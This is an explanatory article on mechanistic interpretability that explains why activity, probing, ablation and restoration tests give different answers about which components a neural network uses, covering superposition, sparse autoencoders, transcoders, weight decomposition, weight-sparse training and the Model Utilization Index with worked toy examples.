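# Measuring which components a neural network uses for a task

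## What it means for a network to use a component

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts using examples. A large language model has billions of them. Nobody specifies what each part of the network is for, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by recording what the parts do while the network runs, or by altering them and observing the output. One of the field's basic questions is which components a network uses for a given task, such as adding two numbers or refusing a harmful request. A component here is any part that a researcher can measure or alter separately. The answer matters for explaining an output and for removing a behaviour without damaging the rest of the network.

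"Use" can mean several things, and common measurements test for different ones. Much of the confusion in this area comes from taking evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at each position. It first turns every token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer in turn then adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back, while the stream itself does no processing.

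Every layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information between positions. A head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the current position. In "The Colosseum is in", a head might carry something about the Colosseum to the last word, where the model has to produce "Rome". Programmers usually stack the heads' outputs and multiply them by one matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running each head alone and adding up the results. This equivalence makes it reasonable to study one head as a component.

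The second block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. Each number in the middle belongs to a neuron, and there are typically four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) defines a neuron as the pair of weight vectors that determine what it responds to and what it adds to the stream. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

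An activation is the number or vector that a component produces on a given input: a single number for a neuron, a vector for a head. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next word. Since each block only ever adds to the stream, its final state is a plain sum:

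final stream = embedding + all attention-head outputs + all MLP outputs

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by unrolling the layer-by-layer update. They leave out a normalisation step that, for a fixed input, mostly rescales the contributions. Newer designs change the blocks but keep the addition. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, sends each token through only some of its MLP sub-networks.

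The sum already shows why a large activation need not have a large effect. What a neuron adds directly to the logit of some token is its activation multiplied by the dot product of two vectors, the one the neuron adds to the stream and the one that the final matrix holds for that token. A neuron with activation 3 and a dot product of 0 adds nothing to that logit. With activation 0.1 and a dot product of 20, a neuron adds 2. (Indirect effects through later layers come on top, and no simple product gives those.)

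### Five claims and a network of four units

People who say that a model uses a component for a task may mean that the component is active, informative, necessary, sufficient or specific. A component is *active* if its activation is well away from zero while the model does the task, and *informative* if an observer could predict something about the task from its activation. It is *necessary* if the output gets worse when a researcher ablates it, which means setting its contribution to zero or some other fixed value. It is *sufficient* if it can produce the behaviour when the other components are ablated. It is *specific* if all this holds for the task in question but not for everything else the model does.

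A very small network is enough to pull these apart. It has four units, A, B, C and C′, each either 0 or 1, and its output is

y = 0·A + 5·B + 2·max(C, C′)

Suppose we run the network on 100 inputs. A fires (takes the value 1) on all of them, B fires on 10, and C and C′ both fire on the same 60. The mean output is 5 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.7.

| Component | Inputs on which it fires | Fall in mean output when zeroed | Mean output when all others are zeroed |
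|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C′ | 60 | 0 | 1.2 |
| C and C′ together | 60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A is active on every input but carries no information, since it never varies. C is informative because its value is enough to tell whether the output contains the extra 2. But C is not necessary, because C′ fires on the same inputs and the maximum of the two stays at 1 when either is removed. B is necessary, since removing it lowers ten of the outputs by 5. It is not sufficient for the network's behaviour as a whole, because setting everything else to zero lowers the mean output from 1.7 to 0.5.

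A ranking by activity puts A first and B last, which is wrong about both, because A does nothing and B is the only unit whose removal on its own changes any output. Removing units one at a time gets A and B right but gives C the same score as A. Removing C alone does not change the output, but this does not show that the network makes no use of C. Removing units in pairs would reveal C's role, but a layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. Real models do contain components that compensate when another is removed.

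The numbers also depend on the inputs. Removing B causes a fall of 5 on each input where B fires, but the mean fall is only 0.5 because B rarely fires. On a test set where B fired half the time, the mean fall would be 2.5, and B would outrank C and C′ together if they still fired on 60 inputs. The table does not show specificity because the network has only one task. If it had a second output, z = 4·B, B would be necessary for both tasks, but no measurement on y could show that.

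### Activity and information in real models

Language models have a fairly close counterpart to A, except that the models often cannot work without it. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a handful of numbers in the residual stream are enormous. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a hidden state stand out, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median. They occur in fixed places, and their values barely change from input to input. Setting those four to zero raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values left it at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these activations as constants that carry almost no information about the particular input.

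A network does not always need its very large activations. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. Zeroing the massive activations raised the perplexity of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 7.26 to 18,441, but raised that of Gemma-3-12B only from 5.49 to 5.52. They found no clear sign that distinguishes the models that break from those that do not, so researchers have to intervene on a large activation to find out whether a model needs it.

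Inferring that a network uses information because it contains that information has a longer record of failure. Researchers usually look for the information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task. A probe still predicted tense from one model's activations with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model of the same design trained on ordinary data. Guessing gives 50%. Most of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. In a companion experiment with random starting vectors, accuracy dropped to about 61%. A network can therefore contain information simply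 because training did not remove it.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a small network built so that a probe finds information that has no causal role. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both this layer and the refusal. The correlation would then be real even though this layer did not contribute to the refusal. Observation alone shows only that refusal can be decoded from the layer.

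Older probing results come from small models, but recent work still finds a gap between what probes detect and what a network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of Gemma-2-9B into learned features and ranked them in two ways: by alignment with a probe for truthfulness, and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top features in the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On statements not used in the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12% flipped by features high on both rankings and 8.5% by those high only on probe alignment. The features the probe picks out therefore do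 affect answers, but the probe is a poor guide to which features matter most. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a starker gap in a recurrent model that solves puzzles such as Sudoku, where removing the directions that probes had found had about as much effect as removing random ones.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) compares how well the category above a concept can be decoded with how strongly the same directions control the model's word predictions. Two Llama models score fairly high on both measures. In Qwen3 14B, the category can often be decoded reasonably well, but the directions have only a weak effect on predictions. Models therefore sometimes use the information a probe can decode, but the probe cannot show when they do.

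### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Interventions provide better evidence, but that evidence can be interpreted in more ways. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. They illustrate this with a hypothetical mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize". Suppose a researcher overwrites one activation at a time with its value from a run on random words. Overwriting the head, the neuron, or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so all of them are necessary. The researcher then runs the model on random words and restores one activation at a time from the "Nobel Peace" run. Only restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back.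 Restoring the head is not sufficient, because the neuron also needs "Peace".

The neuron passes the sufficiency test because its restored activation already includes the result of the head's computation. We therefore learn little about whether earlier components matter from finding that a late one is sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the general pattern using logic gates. If a result needs both of two components (AND), removing either one breaks it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough (OR), removing only one has no effect, and restoring either one brings the result back. C and C′ are an OR pair. In the table above, zeroing only C has no effect, while keeping only C gives 1.2. Removal tests alone will therefore systematically miss components in OR pairs, and restoration tests alone will miss those in AND pairs.

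An intervention can also succeed by a route that the network does not normally take. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case in which Makelov and colleagues overwrote activations along a direction with two parts. One part tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, and the other can drive the output but is normally dormant. The edit passes a signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer. The direction is therefore useful for controlling the output, but the edit does not show how the network normally arrives at its answers. Necessity and sufficiency are always relative to the intervention and the inputs that a researcher tried.

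Whether a component is specific to a task gets less attention than it should. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt Freiesleben's two-part test, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer add without it. Taken literally, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B would qualify, since they are present on every input and removing them gives the model infinite perplexity, which leaves it unable to add. They would qualify equally for grammar or geography, so only a comparison with other tasks can rule them out.

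### Lesions and a microprocessor

Neuroscientists faced this problem long before language models existed. Since Paul Broca's reports in the 1860s on patients who had lost their speech, they have inferred what a brain region does from which abilities are lost when it is damaged. They have no known right answer to check these inferences against.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied a system whose workings are already known. They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari game console, and treated its 3,510 transistors as neurons and three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still boot. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three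 games. Some of the remaining transistors stopped exactly one game when removed, and by the usual logic of lesion studies these would be "Donkey Kong transistors" or "Space Invaders transistors".

No transistor is specific to one game. Jonas and Kording explain that the transistors implement simple functions, such as adders, which any program may use. Each lesion result correctly showed that a transistor was necessary for a game. The mistake was to claim that the transistor was also specific to that game, because this claim rested on a comparison with two other games and would probably not hold if a fourth were tested. The 1,565 "unnecessary" transistors call for similar caution, because the test covered only whether the games booted, not whether they could be played.

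Jonas and Kording's observational measures did no better. Some transistors switched on and off at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, as a neuron in the visual system might. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they showed as examples had no direct part in setting that brightness. A statistical summary of all the activity recovered important signals, including the chip's clock, but gave little idea of how the processor computes.

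A processor is not a trained network, and Jonas and Kording advise caution in generalising from it, but their criticism of the lesion experiment applies well to networks. A game uses nearly every part of the chip at once, so researchers learn little about what a part contributes by seeing that the game fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more meaningful if the chip had been running a program that repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study language models can partly achieve this kind of isolation by comparing inputs that differ in only one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

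## Choosing the units to measure

Jonas and Kording could use the transistor as their unit because it is the most obvious part of a chip. A transformer has several possible units, and any count or ranking of components depends on which kind a researcher picks. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) work with a small language model that has 4 layers, 24 attention heads and 12,288 MLP neurons. They also split its weight matrices into 38,912 smaller pieces, of which only about 10,000 ever matter for the output. A claim that 1% of this model's components handle a task could mean about 120 neurons, about 100 of the pieces that matter, or a quarter of one head.

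The same computation can have several equally correct descriptions, and components that exist in one description do not exist in another. This is a harder problem than choosing the size of the units.

### Turning the axes

For example, a network might have two possible inputs and a layer with two units. The first input gives the activation vector (1, 0) and the second gives (0, 1), so each unit is active on exactly one input. The next weight matrix is the single row (3, 5), which turns these vectors into the outputs 3 and 5.

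Now turn the axes by 45 degrees and undo the turn in the next weight matrix:

| | Original axes | Turned axes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the first input | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations on the second input | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Next weights | (3, 5) | (−1.41, 5.66) |
| Outputs | 3 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Nonzero units per input | 1 | 2 |
| Outputs with unit 1 zeroed | 0 and 5 | 4 and 4 |
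| Outputs with unit 2 zeroed | 3 and 0 | −1 and 1 |

The two networks give the same output on every input, but in one of them each unit responds to a single input, while in the other both units respond to both inputs. Ablation results also depend on the choice of axes. Zeroing unit 1 in the original axes removes one output and leaves the other unchanged, but in the rotated axes it changes both outputs by 1, in opposite directions.

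In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the general argument using word embeddings. If the embedding is multiplied by any invertible matrix M and the following weights by M⁻¹, the model's outputs stay the same, but the embedding's axes are completely different. They say that such a representation has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out any set of axes. This is also true of the residual stream, because the blocks read from it and write to it through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. The normalisation step in most current models divides by the vector's length, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Training may still favour some axes, because the massive activations described earlier always occur in the same few coordinates of the stream, which would be odd if all directions were alike.

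Neurons are different because a nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. Suppose the layer applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The original vector (0, 1) passes through unchanged, but the turned vector (−0.71, 0.71) becomes (0, 0.71), and the next weights then give 4 instead of 5. Turning the axes now changes what the network computes, so neurons have a privileged basis. This encourages features to line up with individual neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee they will.

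### More features than neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. For example, one neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Its activity is hard to interpret because a high value could indicate either feature, and removing the neuron affects both.

A poor choice of axes is enough to cause this. Each turned unit in the table responds to both inputs, although two units are enough to represent two features separately. Elhage and colleagues focus on another cause, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In that case no choice of axes can give every feature its own unit. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary in which Neel Nanda writes that superposition in neurons implies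 polysemanticity, but not the reverse.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a small example, with three colours in two dimensions:

red = (1, 0)  green = (−0.5, 0.87)  blue = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can detect red by taking the dot product of the activation vector with red's direction. This gives 1 for red and −0.5 for green or blue, and a ReLU sets the −0.5 to zero. The same works for the other two colours, so two units can store three features without confusion as long as only one colour is present. If red and green occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1.

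Ablating either unit here affects more than one colour, so neither is "the unit for" any colour. Zeroing the first unit erases red and weakens green and blue by a quarter. Zeroing the second leaves red intact, but green and blue both become (−0.5, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that networks arrive at such arrangements through ordinary training. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

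h = Wx  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with some probability (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the squared error of the recovered features, with more weight on the more important ones. With five features, two dimensions and 0% sparsity, the model gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. The same model without the ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions.

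An example with two features stored in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, shows why sparsity matters. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then h = 1, the two readings are 1 and −1, and the ReLU sets the false −1 to zero. If both are present with equal values, they cancel and the model loses both. When each feature occurs independently on 10% of inputs, exactly one is present on 18% of inputs and both on only 1%. Sharing the dimension therefore works better than storing just one feature, which would mean missing the other on 10% of inputs.

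High-dimensional spaces make it easier for a network to use superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what to generalise from their toy models to real networks.

### Early evidence from image models

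Researchers disagreed about whether single neurons are worth studying before anyone had a worked-out theory of superposition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the images that most strongly activated a given unit, the usual way to work out what a unit responds to. They then did the same for random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of all the units. In a network for handwritten digits and in the image classifier AlexNet, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as those for a single unit. The top images for one random direction, for example, were digits with a round top stroke. They concluded that the units were no better than a random basis for inspecting what a layer represents.

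In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored units instead of inspecting them by eye. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and marked the image regions where each unit's activation was in its top 0.5%. They compared these regions with regions that people had labelled for about 1,200 concepts, such as lamps or grass. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with a concept (the area in both regions divided by the area in either) exceeded 0.04. After a random rotation of the 256 axes, the layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotated layer still contained the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation.

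Bau and colleagues have the stronger evidence. Their overlap score covers a whole dataset, while a handful of top images is weak evidence of how a direction behaves on other images, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge. An overlap of 4% is a low threshold, but the rotated units were held to the same one. The result shows that these neurons line up with human concepts far better than chance, but not that the network uses the neurons, because neither group altered a unit to see how the output changed.

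### Layers, heads and neurons

Whole layers and attention heads are the easiest units to measure. They are exact parts of the model, they need no extra training, and there are few enough that a researcher can ablate every one. But the results are coarse. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that knowing which head matters does not explain the activations passing through it. Head boundaries may also be in the wrong place. When Bushnaq and colleagues split up the attention matrices of their model, the resulting pieces, including those that direct attention to the previous token, typically spanned several heads. A ranking of heads would divide such a mechanism among several entries, which might all look unimportant.

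Neurons are finer units, but "MLP neuron" has meant different things in practice. Many studies that compared neurons with learned features used the outputs of the MLP layer's second matrix, the output projection, instead of the neurons' own activations. These outputs are coordinates of the residual stream, so they have no privileged basis.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons, the values before a layer's output projection, with the output coordinates after it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentence openings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They scored every component, kept the highest-scoring ones and set the rest to their average values. Then they measured faithfulness, the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remained. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons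 than output coordinates, even though each layer has 3.5 times as many neurons. They suspect the reason is the neurons' privileged basis. With a better scoring method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. This total also depends on how components are counted, and they count the same neuron at two token positions as two components.

### Learned features

If superposition is common, a researcher may want units that are not in the model at all. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors from one place in the model as combinations of a few features. In the version that Ge and colleagues use, it takes an activation vector x and computes

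f = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)  (encoder)

x̂ = W_D f  (decoder)

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

Each entry of the vector f is the activation of one feature, and f has many more entries than x. Each column of W_D is the direction that the corresponding feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature activations, weighted by λ. The penalty pushes most of these activations to zero.

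In the three-colour example, suppose the SAE has three features and no bias, with the colour directions as both the rows of W_E and the columns of W_D. For green, W_E x is (−0.5, 1, −0.5), the ReLU turns this into (0, 1, 0), and the decoder returns green exactly. The SAE thus replaces two polysemantic units with three features that each represent one colour.

For red and green together, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43), which is half of the true vector. The other half is the reconstruction error. The penalty causes some error even when green appears alone. With λ = 0.2, the loss for green is lowest at a feature activation of 0.9, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

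Real SAEs therefore account for an activation only up to an error term, x = x̂ + ε, and a researcher has to decide what to do with ε. Ge and colleagues remove it from their circuits because nobody can interpret it. The evaluation that Arora and colleagues follow allows the error term to count as a component, so a circuit of 50 "features" might include one that holds everything the dictionary missed. The error can matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million features. The resulting model predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training compute.

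Supporters of SAEs accept this drawback because the features are easier to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are also better than neurons for identifying what the network uses. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) favours features for factual recall, while Arora and colleagues find neurons just as good for verb agreement.

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not how a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder does the latter. Its encoder and decoder have the same form, but x is now the input to an MLP layer and the target is the layer's output y:

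loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The transcoder can then stand in for the layer. Ge and colleagues value it because it makes the connections between features fixed numbers. A feature's direct contribution to a feature in a later transcoder is its activation times the dot product of its decoder column with the later feature's encoder row, and that dot product is the same for every input. Through a real MLP, the strength of a connection depends on which neurons the rest of the input has activated. But the transcoder is a separate function fitted to imitate the layer, so it may get the right output in a different way.

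Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from a single layer but writes to several, with a separate decoder vector for each. This can make circuits much shorter, since one feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model whose true circuit is known to show that these transcoders can also omit real steps. Suppose one layer computes B from A and the next computes C from B. A feature that reads A can write both B and C directly. The output will be correct, but the description of the circuit will leave out the step from B to C. A researcher relying on that description would wrongly expect C to remain when B is removed.

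### Splitting the weights

All of these units are activations or substitutes for them. Another approach is to divide up the weights, which do the computing. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes along one direction, U. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can handle superposition.

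A small trained network assigns each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every input. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. This leaves a piece with g = 1 unchanged, while pieces with g = 0 may shrink by any amount and in any combination. A penalty pushes all the values of g towards zero, so a piece should keep a high value only if it is needed to preserve the output on that input. Ablating one unit at a time marks both C and C′ as unimportant in the four-unit network from the previous section, but this rule could not.

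The method works well on toy models where the answer is known. On the model with five features in two dimensions, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey allowed 20 pieces. Only five ended up with a non-negligible size, and each matched the direction of one feature almost perfectly. They then inserted an extra matrix that copies its two-dimensional input, and the method found two pieces for it. SAEs and transcoders handle this case badly because a larger dictionary can always split such a map into more and finer features, so the number of "components" depends on the dictionary size. The method's pieces must add up to the original matrix, which removes the incentive to keep splitting.

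The 2026 successor scales the idea up to the 67-million-parameter language model from the start of this section. Its main change is that it shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces not only by random amounts but also by amounts an adversary chooses to do the most damage. Bushnaq and colleagues find that the model needs an average of 205 of its roughly 10,000 working pieces at each token position. They distinguish causal importance from activation, which measures how strongly the current input drives a piece. A piece can respond strongly and still be unimportant if later parts of the model suppress its effect.

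These numbers come with a substantial error. With only the important pieces switched on, the model's prediction loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The adversary can also break the description with enough optimisation. The divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's is 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that some combination of "unimportant" pieces matters very much.

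Bushnaq and colleagues compared weight pieces with transcoder features, two kinds of unit that are hard to count on the same basis. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, while a weight piece belongs to one matrix, and each MLP layer has two matrices. The researchers therefore counted in three ways: active elements per module, active elements per reconstructed MLP output, and total active parameters. At equal counts, weight pieces preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders on all three measures. Most of this advantage came from differences in what the methods were trained to reproduce, and weight pieces no longer had a clear lead when all methods were given the same objective.

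### Training with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the network itself rather than the way its computation is described. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

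Sparse weights make the axes of the stream matter too. If a neuron's incoming weights are (3, 0), the 45-degree turn makes them (2.12, 2.12), which doubles the number of nonzero weights. The turned network would break the sparsity limit. Gao and colleagues can therefore reasonably treat single stream coordinates as components, a choice that would be arbitrary in an ordinary (dense) model.

"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" tests sparse models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, it searches for the smallest set of components that can still do the task when all the others are fixed at their average values. These circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early MLP layer, one neuron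 responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

A circuit for nested lists passed a more demanding test. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

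Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, and harder tasks still involve polysemantic components. A year later, Barez and colleagues still call it a challenge to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for quotation mark type changed the dense model's answer, but the researchers call these results preliminary.

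Even in a sparse model, most individual weights are hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) zeroed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in a text the predictions changed. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%. On new text, the rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model and 9.6% of those from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% for two dense models.

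The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues and presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. If so, the search for a small circuit may find a simple way of doing the task that the full network does not use. Gao and colleagues concede that fixing the other components at their averages is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

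## Counting which units are active

The least compute-intensive way to look for the units a model uses is to run it on a task and record which ones are active. A researcher runs the model on a set of inputs, records each unit's activation (or a score computed from it), counts the unit as active if that value is above a chosen cutoff, and combines the results from all tokens and inputs.

That last step can change the answer. In the four-unit network from the first section, A fires on all 100 inputs, C and C′ on 60, and B on 10. If a unit counts when it fires at least once, all four count. If it has to fire on at least 60% of inputs, A, C and C′ count. If it has to fire on every input, only A counts, even though it has no effect on the output. Researchers use all three rules. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), for example, has a baseline that assigns a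 neuron to a language only if its activation stays above zero throughout every sentence in that language. Testing more inputs can only remove units under this rule, and can only add them under the rule that a unit has to fire at least once.

### The Model Utilization Index

Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Model Utility Law*, proposed an activity count as a supplement to benchmark scores. If two people do equally well in an exam, they reason, the one who needed less effort is probably the more capable. They take a model's effort to be the share of its units that a task activates, and call this share the Model Utilization Index (MUI):

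MUI = units over the cutoff on at least one sample / all units

A sample is one benchmark question together with the model's response. The units are either MLP neurons or SAE features. For a neuron, the cutoff applies to a score:

neuron score = activation × (output weights · unembedding vector of the token)

Researchers call this product the neuron's direct logit contribution. The unembedding vector is the final matrix's entry for a token, in this case the token the model produces next. An SAE feature's score is its activation.

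The neuron score is better than raw activation because a neuron whose output is unrelated to the token scores near zero. But it omits a neuron's effects through later layers. Suppose an early neuron with activation 2 detects a plural subject, and its dot product with "are" is 0.1, so its score is 0.2. If a later neuron reads that signal and adds 3 to the logit of "are", both neurons contributed to the increase, but only the later one gets a high score. The count also excludes attention heads. The score can also miss neurons that lower the logits of competing tokens. A neuron that raises every logit by 3 gets a score of 3, even though it doesn't change any probability.

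The feature score omits even the direct path, so a strongly active feature can count towards the MUI without affecting anything downstream.

Both scores also depend on what the model wrote, so a neuron that pushes the model towards a wrong answer counts like any other. Cao and colleagues compared equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses and found no significant difference in MUI. They take this as a sign that the index is reliable, but it also means that the index does not distinguish neurons that help with a task from neurons that cause errors.

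### What the cutoff does to the count

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and a researcher selects the top 1%, or ten neurons, at every token. After 100 tokens, the number of distinct neurons selected could be anywhere from 10, if the same ones rank highest every time, to all 1,000. The total can therefore be between 1% and 100% of the layer, even though the number selected at each token is fixed. Longer responses would also tend to give higher totals.

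Cao and colleagues use a different rule, which avoids most of the problem with length. For each response, they pool the scores of all neurons in a layer at all tokens, and set the cutoff so that the number of scores above it is 0.1% of the number of neurons in the layer. A layer of 10,000 neurons therefore contributes at most ten neurons per response, however long the response is, and fewer if the same neuron has several of the top scores at different tokens. They found no significant difference in MUI between longer and shorter samples.

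"Effort" is therefore a doubtful name for what the MUI measures. A hard question and a trivial one can each add at most 0.1% of the neurons, so the MUI cannot show that the model worked harder on one of them. Each layer also contributes its full quota of neurons, even if its highest score is tiny. The MUI rises when the top-scoring neurons vary between responses. With 100 questions, it can range from about 0.1%, if the same neurons score highest every time, to 10%, if each response adds only new ones.

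The results in Cao and colleagues' appendix fit this reading. In the MATH benchmark of competition problems, the hardest questions alone gave a lower MUI than an equal mix of all five difficulty levels. Mixing subjects did raise it. About 600 samples covering mathematics, coding and general questions gave roughly the same MUI as 1,200 of one kind. *EffiEval* (2025) uses the count this way, to choose a small set of test questions that together activate as many neurons as possible. This is a sensible use of the index, and it doesn't require the neurons to measure effort.

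The number of questions matters as well, because a new question can add neurons to the count but never remove any. These are the neuron-based values, in percent, that Cao and colleagues report for three models:

| Benchmark | Questions | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (coding) | 164 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| MBPP (coding) | 500 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
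| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,172 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
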